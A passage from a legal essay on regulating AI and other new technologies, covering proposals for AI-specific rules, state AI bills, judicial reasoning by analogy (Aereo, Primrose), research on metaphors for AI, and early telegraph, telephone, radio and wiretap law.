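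Finally, responsibility is more scattered. A developer who builds a task-specific system often works with the customer and knows what it is for. With a general-purpose model, one company may train it, another adapt it and a third put it into an app. The first can say that it could not have foreseen the harm, much as a telephone maker can't foresee a crime that people arrange by phone. Product liability law has a rule about components, under which the maker of a part is generally liable only if the part was defective or the maker took a substantial role in fitting it into the product. That works for a bolt, which is still a bolt after someone has put it in a car. Further training changes the model itself, and a court would have to work out, at some expense, who had changed what. (Much of this difficulty disappears when the company that trained the model also sells the chatbot, as OpenAI does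 with ChatGPT.)

### What Wang and colleagues would do

Wang and colleagues mainly recommend regulating what people do with AI and what happens as a result, whatever the technique, rather than writing a comprehensive AI code. Dickinson could accept much of this. Unlike him, they think that regulators often need new tools to enforce even existing laws, and that a few dangers justify rules for the technology itself.

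They set three conditions for such rules. Technology-neutral law must be impractical for addressing the risk. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. Sexual images that AI makes of real people without their consent may qualify, because anyone can produce them instantly and in bulk, and punishing the culprits afterwards comes too late. A law could require image generators to block such images.

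These conditions are harder to apply to catastrophes. Wang and colleagues think that the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons, or of people losing control of an advanced system, may justify acting before any harm occurs. But they also want the harm to be "evidence-based", and they concede that such events have little or no history to estimate their probability from. Legislators who require strong evidence will probably reject the rules for which early action matters most, but without that requirement they could justify almost any rule.

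Their last recommendation is to look at the whole "risk chain", the steps by which an intention becomes a harm. A person who wants to make a bioweapon needs an idea, the data for a pathogen, a living sample, and then the means to grow, test and release it. Governments have mostly controlled the materials and the laboratories. Those controls may still work if AI supplies only knowledge, but they may fail if it finds a recipe that uses unrestricted ingredients. Looking at the whole chain applies Lessig's point about architecture to a more dangerous setting, and it can lead to laws that are not about AI, such as a duty on suppliers to screen orders for biological materials.

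### When two general laws apply at once

General law can also fail when too much of it applies at once. AI developers need enormous quantities of data, and in the United States both copyright and privacy law apply to it. Solow-Niederman (2026) argues in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* that the two fields are collapsing into each other. Doctrinal collapse occurs when two fields govern the same thing, the boundary between them blurs, and their aims cannot be reconciled. Copyright gives authors limited property rights to encourage them to create. American privacy law is mainly meant to give people control over information about themselves, usually through a notice and a request for consent.

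OpenAI, for example, says that training on "publicly available internet materials" is fair use, which would defeat a copyright claim if the courts agree. Calling the materials public also weakens a privacy claim, because American law gives little protection to information that people have exposed in public. But public availability matters for different reasons in the two fields. The copyright question depends on what keeps people writing, and the privacy question depends on how much control people ought to keep over things like their old forum posts.

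Solow-Niederman objects that a company can treat data as public when it collects the data and as private when others want to see it. Authors suing OpenAI asked for a dataset used to train one of its models, and the company resisted, arguing in part that the dataset was proprietary. When newspapers wanted OpenAI to preserve records of what ChatGPT had told its users, the company cited the users' privacy.

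The two claims contradict each other less than they seem to, because trade secret law can protect a collection of facts that are each public. But together they put outsiders at a disadvantage, since people who can't find out whether a company trained on their words will struggle to use either copyright or privacy law against it.

Solow-Niederman distinguishes this from a gap in the law and from regulatory arbitrage, where a company arranges its business to come under a more lenient regime. Here the company stays under both regimes and tries to keep its total costs down. Copyright is currently more expensive because of the many lawsuits, so companies "buy" data from other businesses, in deals that bypass the people the data are about, or "ask" their own users for broad consent in the terms of service. Both methods favour companies that already have plenty of money or users.

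None of this proves that AI needs its own statute. Solow-Niederman blames how lawmakers have divided the law of data, rather than the speed of technology, and looks for remedies partly in conflict of laws, the field that Goldsmith thought sufficient for the internet. But the argument is still a problem for anyone who would simply extend general law, because courts can extend each field sensibly and make the combination worse. A statute that settled when training data count as public, for both purposes, might be simpler.

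### More than a thousand bills

American state lawmakers are already legislating on AI while this debate continues. They introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Less of the new law is specific to AI than those numbers suggest. California amended its consumer privacy act to make clear that it covers personal information in the output of AI systems, and Tennessee extended performers' existing rights to AI imitations of their voices. Both states updated an existing law to cover a new technology, as Congress did when it added cars to the whisky law. Colorado's 2024 act comes closer to a law written for the technology, since it requires developers of "high-risk" systems to use "reasonable care" to guard against discrimination. But reasonable care is the old standard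 of negligence, and the state postponed the act until at least June 2026.

More than half the states have laws on deceptive AI-generated election material, and nearly all have laws on intimate deepfakes. The election laws have fared worse in court. Federal judges blocked California's and Hawaii's because they were broad enough to discourage parody and satire.

### Whether such laws go out of date

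Dickinson's objection that detailed rules soon become obsolete is fairly strong for AI, and Wang and colleagues largely accept it for laws that depend on technical measurements. Some proposals impose duties on any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers have since found ways to get strong performance from much less computation. Such a threshold can exclude a system that took little computation to train but spreads misinformation, and cover a large climate model that harms nobody.

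Law written for a specific technology can also encourage evasion. European rules on genetically modified crops applied to plants altered by recombinant DNA technology, which lets scientists change chosen genes. The public was worried about the resulting crops, but the rules covered only those made by this method. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, and kept selling altered crops outside the rules. The risks of these crops may have been as great or greater.

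Wang and colleagues therefore want legislators to plan regular reviews from the start, and to revise the whole framework rather than just the number. They add in a footnote that precise rules are more to blame than laws about a particular technology. For example, a requirement that image generators block fake nudes of real people applies to a particular technology but leaves the method open, so better filters would not make it obsolete. Kaminski lists other ways to keep law current, such as expert agencies, supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules, and technical standards that specialists can update.

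General law also goes out of date, and people may take longer to notice. Engineers can see when a computation threshold no longer identifies the dangerous models. But after the internet arrived, nothing in the wording of the ban on selling pornography to minors showed that it had stopped protecting many of them.

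## The case for distrusting analogies, and proposed tests for a good one

Judges who extend an old rule and legislators who copy one both start from a comparison with something older. Some legal theorists think such a comparison proves nothing by itself. This debate long predates proposals to regulate AI, and one of its standard examples is a theft on a steamboat.

In 1896 New York's highest court heard a claim by a steamboat passenger whose money had disappeared from his cabin while he slept. Innkeepers were liable for a guest's loss even if nobody at the inn had been careless, whereas railways were liable to passengers in sleeping berths only if they had failed to take ordinary care. The court called the steamboat a "floating inn" and applied the innkeeper's rule to its owner. But a steamboat is also like a train, since it transports people while they sleep. Theorists disagree about what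 justified the court in comparing the steamboat to an inn rather than a train.

### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on reasons

In the 1940s Edward Levi, an American law professor, gave what became the standard account of how judges reason by analogy. A judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule behind the earlier one and applies it to the later one. Schauer and Spellman (2017) explain in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* that Levi thought the judge and the lawyers on both sides had a good deal of freedom to stress some similarities and ignore others. In *Legal Reason* (2005), a defence of analogy, Weinreb complains that even Levi considered the method rationally "flawed", and that nobody who admits this explains how a flawed method could do the good Levi claimed for it.

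Cass Sunstein, another American law professor, explains that analogies let people who disagree about principles agree about results. One judge might hold innkeepers liable because sleeping guests can't guard their belongings, and another because the threat of liability stops innkeepers from robbing their guests. Both can agree that a steamboat passenger is in the same position as a guest at an inn, without settling which reason is right. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". He also likes that it lets courts move in small steps and put off broad rules until they need them.

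This works as long as the different reasons lead to the same result. New technology often makes them lead to different results, as self-driving cars do with the reasons for a speed limit, and then someone has to decide what the rule is for.

Sunstein seems to accept this. In *Analogical Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2021), he breaks the process into five steps. The source case has certain features. The target shares some of them and has others of its own. The law treats the source in a certain way. Some principle, which the judge may discover or create while comparing the two, explains that treatment. The target should get the same treatment because the principle covers it too. He calls finding the principle the crucial and hardest step.

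### Whether the rule does all the work

Sceptics reply that once a judge has the principle, the comparison is redundant. Alexander (1996), in *Bad beginnings*, calls analogical reasoning in law a fantasy that keeps returning after its critics think they have refuted it. Any two things are alike in countless ways. A green hat and a green truck, for example, have the same colour. A judge needs a rule to know whether the colour matters, and can then apply that rule directly to the new case.

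Schauer and Spellman illustrate the argument with *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a New York court let the owner of a defective car sue the manufacturer, although he had bought it from a dealer. Suppose someone later falls ill after eating contaminated canned artichokes and wants to sue the canner. The court held Buick responsible because a carelessly made car is likely to be dangerous, so the canner's liability depends on whether carelessly canned artichokes are too, not on how much artichokes resemble cars.

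Richard Posner, a federal judge and scholar, thought that policy usually decides cases that judges appear to decide by analogy. In a 2006 review of Weinreb's book, which the blog post *Analogies* (2006) quotes, he called judges' reasoning by analogy "a surface phenomenon". In his view, a judge should read earlier cases for the policies behind them and ask whether any difference in the new case makes those policies inapplicable.

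In 1914, a California court held that the owner of an elevator owed its passengers the highest degree of care, as a railway or other common carrier does. A note in the *Yale Law Journal* praised the law for "recognizing" the analogy, and explained that people in elevators and trains entrust their lives to whoever runs the machine. That is a sensible reason for the rule, but the court never gave it. As Schauer and Spellman point out, the judges described one earlier case after another without explaining what makes an elevator similar to a train.

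I think this is the strongest reason for distrust.

A judge who says only that an elevator is like a train has made a choice that people could reasonably dispute, but has given no reason for them to examine. If the judge stated the principle that a person who controls a machine should take extreme care of the people inside it, anyone could argue about whether that is right.

The comparison may still be useful, because a judge may not know the rule until after comparing the cases. The legal scholar Scott Brewer describes legal analogy as a form of abduction, or reasoning from an observation to its best explanation, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a diagnosis. The judge notices a similarity, proposes a rule that would explain why it matters, checks the rule against other cases, and then revises the rule or abandons the analogy.

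A judge deciding the steamboat case might start with the rule that anyone who rents out a bed must compensate the sleeper for theft. That rule covers inns and steamboats, but it also covers railway berths, where courts required proof of carelessness. The judge then has to narrow the rule, perhaps to private rooms, or conclude that the railway cases were wrong. The judge could easily have missed this problem by thinking only about inns instead of comparing all three.

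Schauer and Spellman object that the judge's first impression may still reflect a wish for one side to win, and that Brewer's procedure helps only if it rules out some results the judge could otherwise reach. The objection is fair, but a judge who follows Brewer at least states a rule, which is what Posner wanted. Brewer and Posner give much the same practical advice to anyone regulating a new technology.

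Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, defends reasoning by analogy without claiming that it has any special logical force. Judges who have to study earlier decisions can draw on many examples and the combined work of many colleagues. Studying those decisions also corrects judges' tendency to give past rulings too little weight, and keeps the law from changing abruptly. These benefits are real, but most depend on a large stock of relevant cases. The first judge to hear a dispute about a new technology has few such cases, and the judges who decided them were considering different problems.

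### What legal training adds

Schauer and Spellman agree with the sceptics that an analogy logically needs a principle, but think the sceptics misdescribe how people reason. People who draw an analogy usually go straight from one case to another without consciously thinking of the principle, much as a chess master sees a good move without reciting the theory of chess.

Lawyers are apparently no better than other people at analogies in general. Schauer and Spellman cite a study in which legal education had no statistically significant effect on students' verbal reasoning, which was tested partly with analogies. In some fields experts use analogies less than beginners do, because they know the theory and can apply it directly. But legal training changes which similarities people notice. Most people would find it offensive to compare Nazis with the civil rights marchers of the 1960s, but an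 American free speech lawyer sees at once that officials tried to keep both groups from marching because of their views.

This gives the lawyer's sense of likeness more credit than Alexander does, but it is less reassuring about new technology. Unlike a chess player, who soon finds out that a move was bad, a judge may never learn how an analogy worked out. Legal expertise also covers only the legal half of the comparison. An expert on accident law will see that an opaque bottle and a car are alike in that the buyer can't inspect the inside of either, but will have no special insight into how well a language model's developers can inspect it.

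### Crootof and Ard's test

Some scholars would stop using analogies for new technology altogether. Crootof and Ard think that lawyers can't do without them but should use them more carefully, and they propose a four-part procedure for doing so.

It begins with the legally relevant features, as in the case of the whisky car. These need not be technical, and can include who gains power from the technology, what it lets people do and how it changes their dealings with each other. They also need not be new, a point that Crootof and Ard take from Balkin. Uber transports passengers, and the reasons for many transport-service rules apply to it, even though ride-hailing apps seemed novel.

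The next task is to look for rival analogies. Some companies can switch off a household appliance over the internet after they have sold it. If someone is hurt as a result and sues for negligence, a court could compare the company to an agent who repossesses goods, a public utility or a landlord. Each comparison would give the company a different duty towards its customer, so a judge who thinks of only one has decided which duty applies without noticing the alternatives.

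Anyone who chooses an analogy should then state its limits. Crootof and Ard show that even a name can mislead. If we call a vehicle a "driverless car", we imagine a privately owned car without a driver, rather than one part of a centrally run transport network. After a crash, "driverless car" suggests that nobody was responsible and "self-driving car" suggests that the car was, so both terms draw attention away from the manufacturer.

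Finally, lawmakers and judges should re-examine the analogy as the technology and its uses change. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 put submarines under the rules for surface warships, which could not sink a merchant ship without first getting the people on board to safety. But a submarine has no room for extra passengers and can't safely escort a captured ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, though it still technically binds the countries that agreed to it.

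The submarine rule failed because its drafters overlooked a physical fact they could have checked. The procedure should catch mistakes like that, but it is less likely to help when people agree on the facts but disagree about the rule's purpose.

### An antenna, a cable company or a copy shop

The US Supreme Court faced a disagreement of that kind in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo rented out small antennas that picked up free broadcast television, and sent the programmes to its subscribers over the internet. Each subscriber used a separate antenna and recording. American copyright law gives the owner of a programme the exclusive right to perform it publicly, and the television companies said Aereo was doing so without permission.

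Aereo's lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and a digital video recorder, which viewers may lawfully use. The majority compared it to a cable company, which needs permission or a licence. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card but lets them decide what to copy.

The Court had faced a similar problem in *Fortnightly* (1968), which *Copyright and Analogical Reasoning* (Patry, 2006) describes as one of the copyright cases that Posner and Weinreb argued over. The Court held that a cable company did not "perform" the broadcasts it relayed, because its equipment did much the same job as a viewer's own aerial. Congress rejected that comparison in 1976 and changed the statute to cover cable.

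Crootof and Ard use Aereo to show that every analogy is incomplete, and their procedure also explains why the justices disagreed. If the 1976 change was meant to make businesses pay for relaying broadcasts to subscribers, the relevant feature is the relaying, and Aereo is like a cable company. If the law applies to whoever chooses the programme and starts the transmission, the relevant feature is the subscriber's click, and Aereo is more like a copy shop or an equipment supplier. All three comparisons are accurate. Given what Congress did in 1976, the majority probably described the purpose better, but someone who reads statutes as Bourquin did could easily side with Scalia.

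The majority acknowledged that a cable system sends out its channels continuously, whereas Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber picked a programme. It thought this didn't matter, since neither viewers nor broadcasters would notice the difference. It left open what the ruling meant for services such as online storage. Scalia complained that the majority gave no criteria for deciding which future services were enough like cable.

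He had a point. After losing, Aereo asked for the statutory licence that lets cable companies relay broadcasts for a set fee. The Copyright Office took the view that internet services did not qualify, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy before the end of the year. It was similar enough to a cable company to infringe copyright, but apparently not to get the licence. These outcomes are consistent because the two rules have different purposes, so different features may matter to each. But when a judge says only that one thing is like another, people have to find out through later disputes which features matter for which rule.

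In a generally admiring review, *No Machines in the Garden*, Madison (2021) calls Crootof and Ard's framework a tool for understanding rather than a working method for reaching a judgment, and notes that they never apply all of it to a single case. Aereo supports this assessment, because the framework identifies the question the justices should have argued about but doesn't show how to answer it.

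### "Which analogy?" and "Is there one?"

Crootof and Ard's point about gaps and overlaps applies to analogies too. Someone who asks whether Uber is more like a taxi firm or a data company assumes that one of the two existing sets of rules must apply, and probably not both. If they instead ask whether Uber is like anything the law already covers, and find that every comparison lacks something important, they will naturally conclude that it needs a new law.

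When unions and companies argue over whether gig workers are employees or independent contractors, they are disagreeing about which analogy fits. A legislator who thinks no existing category covers these workers' mix of traits is asking whether any analogy fits.

Crootof asks the second question about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They are close enough to ordinary weapons for the law on lawful weapons to apply. They are a poor match when a court has to decide who is to blame for harm, because an ordinary weapon doesn't act independently. A soldier does, but the threat of punishment can deter a soldier and can't deter a weapon. The closest matches are child soldiers and animals used in combat, and international criminal law holds neither responsible. Crootof concludes that countries need to write new law on accountability. The analogy with ordinary weapons works for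 one rule and fails for another, which is easy to miss if we only ask what such weapons are "like".

For a court, however, the second question doesn't lead directly to new law. Scalia argued that if Aereo had found a loophole, Congress should close it. Had his view prevailed, Aereo would have stayed in business until Congress acted. When a judge finds that no analogy fits, the defendant usually wins, so a company with a new product has a good reason to describe it as unlike anything before it.

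### Calo's method

Ryan Calo, whose account of robots Balkin criticised in 2015, now recommends starting with a definition of the technology rather than an analogy. He set out this procedure in the book *Law and Technology* (2025) and explained it in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. After defining the technology, the analyst separates what is essential to it from what merely happens to be true of the current version, then assesses how it changes what people can do, including people who never use it. The last two steps are to state the values by which to judge those changes and to choose among the legal and political measures available.

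Calo's best example of the first step is a law on driverless cars that Nevada passed at Google's urging. The legislators were thinking of Google's car, in which the computer did all the driving, so their law covered any car in which a computer did something a driver would otherwise do. Makers of luxury cars realised that this included cars that could park themselves or stay in lane. Each would have needed a special licence plate and a $10 million bond. Nevada repealed the law within a year and started again.

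No analogy with an older technology caused that mistake. The legislators took one company's product as typical of everything that would follow, and Crootof and Ard's procedure might not have caught it. (Calo saw something similar at a Senate hearing on police drones, where a small, harmless-looking drone sat on the table throughout. He thinks it distracted the senators from what worried them, which was surveillance from the air.)

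The requirement to state one's values is also useful. Calo accepts that people may aim to restore the balance that existed before a technology arrived, but wants them to defend that aim. Kaminski noted that they tend to assume it instead.

Predicting how a technology will change people's lives is much harder. Calo calls it the most difficult step and borrows techniques such as scenario planning for it. Easterbrook and Sommer thought lawyers were bad at such predictions, and listing techniques doesn't show they were wrong. Gervais (2026), in *A Method for the Madness of Tech Law*, welcomes the book as an alternative to the habit of relying on intuition and analogy, though he thinks readers may want more about power and inequality. The method probably suits legislators' staff and scholars better than judges, who must decide the case in front of them with the evidence the parties bring.

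### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

The advice to look for rival analogies is easy to follow with AI. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 of them. It sorts them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (an adviser, a weapon, a substitute for workers) or what it does to the world (a pollutant, a revolution).

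Each analogy suggests a different policy. Someone who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product safety rules, which may do little about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. If AI is like an adviser, the obvious concerns are confidentiality and whether it serves its user's interests. Comparing AI to electricity draws attention to growth and who shares in it.

Maas describes how two comparisons have shaped the debate on whether researchers should publish AI work that criminals could misuse. Those who see AI as an open science favour publishing. So do many who compare it to computer security, where disclosing a flaw has usually helped defenders, because a software company can fix it. But the comparison with computer security fails if a new AI system makes fraud or propaganda easier, because there may be no flaw to fix and the only defence may be for the public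 to change its habits.

He warns that a favoured analogy hides other possible analogies, may leave out an important trait or suggest one that doesn't exist, and can keep people from understanding the technology in its own terms. To guard against these risks, he proposes asking which features the comparison emphasises, whether they matter, what it conceals, what else AI could be compared to, and which policies and institutions each choice favours.

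Maas also argues that nobody can avoid the problem by defining AI neutrally. He cites a study which found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers tend to define it by its resemblance to human performance, which may lead policymakers to think more about future threats. Definitions, like analogies, can also miss their target. The Outer Space Treaty forbade countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union then developed a weapon that travelled through space without technically going into orbit.

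The figure of 55 is a little misleading because some entries, such as "driver of societal value shifts", aren't comparisons. Maas also says that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is true of a figure of speech, but once a court has settled the purpose of a rule, an analogy can be wrong, as the one between submarines and warships was.

### Whether comparisons change decisions

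All these tests assume that comparisons affect what people decide. In the best-known experiment on this, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) gave students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. The report described crime to some students as a beast preying on the city and to others as a virus infecting it, but was otherwise the same. Roughly seven in ten students who read about the beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of the virus group. Hardly any students named the metaphor as an influence. As Maas points out, enforcement was still the more popular answer in both groups.

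Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) ran four experiments that added a version of the report with no metaphor, and found no difference between the groups. Reading about crime increased people's support for enforcement, whatever the wording. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the effect reappeared. If a single metaphor does shift opinion, the effect is probably modest and depends on the circumstances.

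Writers on AI often cite the original finding with more confidence than this record supports. In *Narrative Frames*, for example, Daniel Stone (2026) calls well-chosen metaphors highly persuasive and worries that talk of an AI "race" leads governments to neglect safety. His classification of 49 types of metaphor, drawn from a database of 685 metaphors and from 82 earlier studies, should help researchers compare their results, but it can't show that the word "race" has changed any government's policy.

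Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the largest collection of the public's own comparisons for AI in *From tools to thieves*. Over twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and kept 11,790 usable answers. People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (about 10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), while only 57 people compared it to a thief.

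To measure how strongly each answer portrayed AI as human, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". By this measure, "AI is a teacher" portrays AI as human. The share of such answers rose by 34% over the period, and the warmth of the answers rose by 41%. Over the same period, people compared AI to a computer less often and to a friend or teacher more often.

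The metaphors and the impressions they conveyed accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% in their willingness to use it, which is a fairly strong relationship for a survey. But people may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, and the survey can't show whether the metaphor caused the distrust. It also didn't measure support for any law.

The evidence on lawyers fits Posner's suspicion better than the idea that metaphors steer people without their noticing. Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson (2007) asked undergraduates in one experiment and law students in another to judge how similar earlier discrimination cases were to a new one. Participants' views on the policy at stake affected how similar they found the cases, mainly when the cases were neither obviously close nor obviously remote. Disputes about new technology usually fall in that middle range.

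Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied which side a fairly weak precedent favored and whether the defendant was likeable, which was legally irrelevant. The defendant's likeability affected the decisions, though the judges did not mention it in their written reasons. The precedent had no detectable effect, but with only 32 judges, the experiment could have missed a modest one. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with 299 judges from seven countries and found that the effect of precedent was barely detectable.

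These judges were working alone on an unfamiliar kind of case, with no higher court to correct them, so precedent may well count for more in ordinary courts. But the results suggest that a judge can write an opinion that passes every test in this section, setting out the relevant features, rival analogies and limits, and still have decided for some other reason. The tests are worth using anyway, because other people can check the stated reason even if it wasn't the real one.

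## Telegraphs, telephones and wiretaps

Posner, Brewer, and Crootof and Ard all want a judge to work out what an old rule is for before applying it to something new. American and British courts have been extending old rules to communications technology since the 1850s, so their decisions give a fair idea of what happens when judges work out a rule's purpose first and when they don't.

### Was a telegraph company a common carrier?

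On the evening of 7 October 1856, a creditor named Parks handed in a message at the telegraph office in Mokelumne Hill, California. A firm that owed Parks $1,800 had failed, and the message told an agent in Stockton to have the firm's property seized. The telegraph company did not send the message that night, and did not tell Parks this until nine the next morning. By the time the agent's papers reached the sheriff, other creditors had claimed all the property.

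In *Parks v. Alta Telegraph Co* (1858), the California District Court judge feared that a mistake over the single word "attach" could ruin a telegraph company. He also thought Parks had shown only a probable loss, which was not enough. Justice Baldwin of the California Supreme Court disagreed on appeal, in *Parks v. Alta Cal. Tel. Co* (1859). He compared the company to a common carrier, such as a stagecoach line that takes parcels for anyone who pays. Under the common law, carriers had to pay for a loss even if they had been careful, unless an act of God or a public enemy had caused it. Baldwin saw no difference in principle between "carrying a message along a wire" and carrying a package along a road. He described the law of telegraphs as "old rules applied to new circumstances".

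A New York court reached a different result in *Breese v. United States Telegraph Co* (1871). A man named Cuyler had telegraphed brokers in New York City to buy $700 of gold. The message arrived as an order for $7,000, and the people he was acting for sold the gold at a loss. Cuyler had written the message on the company's form, which said it was not responsible for mistakes unless the sender had the message repeated, meaning telegraphed back for checking. The court held him to those terms.

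Mandel (2007), in *History Lessons for a General Theory of Law and Technology*, draws three lessons from past disputes, one of which is that existing legal categories may not fit a new technology. *Guideline I* (2007), a short statement of that lesson, illustrates it with Parks and Breese. It criticizes both courts for asking whether a telegraph company was a common carrier instead of why carriers were strictly liable. Carriers were perhaps strictly liable because they could prevent losses more cheaply than their customers could. That reason may not have applied to telegraphs, because customers could cheaply guard against errors by having a message repeated.

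This is a fair criticism of Parks but not of Breese. The New York judge called the carrier question "not very important". He accepted that telegraph companies might be carriers in that they had to take everyone's messages, but denied that this made them insurers. He added that the result would be the same even if it did, because New York let carriers limit their liability by contract. Whether the company was a carrier may not have mattered much in Parks either, because the trial court had found the company's agent grossly negligent, and the rule in Breese also left companies liable for gross negligence.

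Other judges did ask Mandel's question. *Section II The Legal Character Of A Company Working A Telegraph*, from Parsons's treatise on contracts, quotes a New York court that gave two reasons for making carriers insure goods. The rule stopped carriers from conspiring with thieves, and owners who have handed over their goods usually can't show how the loss happened. The court thought these reasons applied less to telegraphs.

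The U.S. Supreme Court gave the fullest answer in *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1894). Primrose, a Philadelphia wool dealer, had sent his agent in Kansas a telegram in a private code, in which "bay" meant "I have bought". An operator took down one dot too many, which changed "bay" to "buy". The agent bought about 300,000 pounds of wool, and Primrose lost over $20,000. The telegram had cost $1.15, and having it repeated to check for errors would have added half that price. The Court held, by six votes to two, that Primrose could recover at most the price of the telegram.

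The Court explained that a carrier holds the goods, which gives it an unusual opportunity to steal them. It can also find out what they are worth and charge accordingly. A telegraph company, by contrast, holds nothing worth stealing. It has to translate the message into electrical signals, which makes mistakes likely, and only the sender knows what a mistake would cost.

That disposes of the worry about thieves, but the carrier's rule also rested on the difficulty of proof, which applied to telegraphs as well. Primrose's lawyers pointed out that a customer could learn how a mistake had happened only from the company that made it. Scientific American's *Decision in a Telegraphic Case* argued that telegraph companies should be held to the carrier's rule because the sender lost control over the message. Primrose's lawyers suggested making the company prove that it had not been careless. This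 would have dealt with the difficulty of proof without turning the company into an insurer, and it was probably a better answer than either extreme.

### The part of carrier law that fitted

Carriers also had to serve everyone alike, and that rule worked well for telegraphs. The Court in Primrose applied it to telegraph companies in the same paragraph where it denied that they were common carriers. Parsons, who warned against forcing new kinds of contract into old classes, accepted the rule too.

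The duty to serve everyone suited the telegraph because the reason for it did not depend on carrying parcels. A carrier offered its services to the whole public, and people's businesses came to depend on it. The same was true of the telegraph, and a company free to pick its customers could have decided which merchant heard the price of cotton first. Nobody needed to settle whether a telegraph company was a common carrier, because the comparison could justify this duty even though it was a poor basis for the carrier's other one.

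Some courts later gave telegraph companies a duty that suited how people used telegrams. *Telegraph Torts* describes how, around 1900, a substantial minority of state courts, mostly rural, made companies pay for the mental anguish of people who did not receive news of a relative's death or injury, although ordinary common law did not allow such claims. These courts had stopped reasoning from what a telegram resembled and instead considered the harm caused by losing one.

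### The telephone as a telegraph

In Britain, the Telegraph Act of 1869 gave the Postmaster General the exclusive right to transmit messages by telegraph wire or by any other apparatus that used "electric signals". When Edison's company began offering telephone service in London ten years later, the government went to court. In *Attorney-General v. Edison Telephone Company* (1880), the High Court held that a telephone was a "telegraph" and that a conversation over it was a telegram, or at least a communication by telegraph (recounted in the Purple Motes blog post *classifying communications services*).

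The company argued that a telephone carried the voice itself, whereas a telegraph carried signals for someone to write down. The judges accepted that nobody in Parliament was thinking of telephones in 1869, but thought Parliament had chosen words broad enough to cover later uses of electricity.

The Post Office let the telephone companies keep operating under licence in return for a tenth of their receipts. It took over the long-distance lines in 1896 and acquired nearly all the rest of the network in 1912. Telephones then stayed under state control for most of the century.

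The government had recently spent millions of pounds buying out the private telegraph companies, and the monopoly protected that investment. A telephone threatened it as much as a rival telegraph would have, so asking what the rule was for would not have helped Edison's company. The judges probably applied the rule correctly, but nobody had considered whether the Post Office ought to run telephones.

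Purple Motes blames Parliament for claiming control over every future form of electrical communication without good reason. It suggests that courts should not read a law as restricting means of communication unknown when it was passed unless lawmakers explicitly considered free speech and association. That rule would have kept the law from covering the telephone in 1880. It would also require legislators to revisit the subject whenever someone invented a new device, as Congress had to do when smugglers started using cars.

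### Radio before broadcasting

Early users of radio treated it as a wireless telegraph, for sending messages from one station to another, often a ship. Even Marconi saw it as a defect that radio waves spread in all directions. *New Technologies and the Law*, by Sawhney, Suri and Lee, describes how institutions built on the telegraph comparison kept pushing radio towards messages between two points, so broadcasting came as a complete surprise.

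American law reflected the comparison. Under the Radio Act of 1912, the Secretary of Commerce in effect kept a register, issuing licences to those who applied. That was adequate for a few stations sending messages to each other. Once many stations wanted to reach the same public, someone had to decide who could use which wavelength and when. The secretary tried, but courts held in 1923 and 1926 that the Act gave him no power to refuse a licence or write such rules. Stations then interfered with each other's signals until Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927.

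Congress still needed a standard for awarding licences. According to Sawhney and colleagues, the standard came from a chance conversation between Senator Clarence Dill and a lawyer on loan from the agency that regulated railways. The lawyer suggested "public interest, convenience and necessity", a phrase from transport and utilities law. A railway regulator could use it to ask whether a town needed another line. By 1930 a court had approved using it to assess the quality of a station's programmes and their value to the community, a much more delicate judgement for officials to make.

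Another of Mandel's lessons is that people often cannot foresee what kinds of dispute a new technology will cause, as happened with radio. In 1912 the telegraph was a good comparison for radio as people then used it, but it became a bad one when the use changed. A judge who had asked all the right questions at the start could still have needed to ask them again ten years later.

Mandel's remaining lesson is that judges should not let the marvels of a technology distort their reasoning. Judges avoided this mistake in the early cases on music and radio. Copyright gave composers the exclusive right to perform their work publicly for profit. Radio stations argued that their performances were not for profit, because listeners paid nothing, and not public, because people heard them at home. The courts rejected both arguments. One observed that the performer was consciously addressing an "unseen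 and widely scattered audience".

The old rule worked here because its purpose was to give composers a share of the money that others made by playing their music to the public. That purpose applied equally whether people listened in a hall or at home. In a 1931 case about a hotel that relayed broadcasts to its guests, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the novelty of the means did not lessen the courts' duty to protect the composer. The old copyright rules therefore suited radio, even though the old licensing rules did not.

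### From wiretaps to telephone numbers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Police generally need a warrant from a judge for anything that counts as a search for evidence, but the Amendment does not restrict conduct that counts as neither a search nor a seizure. Early courts looked for a physical intrusion on private property, which was a workable test while officers usually had to enter a house to find out what people said inside it.

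Roy Olmstead ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle during Prohibition. Federal agents listened to his gang's calls for months by tapping telephone wires in the street and in the basement of an office building. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was not a search. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the agents had not entered anyone's home or office or taken any object. He said the wires were no more part of a house than the highways beside them.

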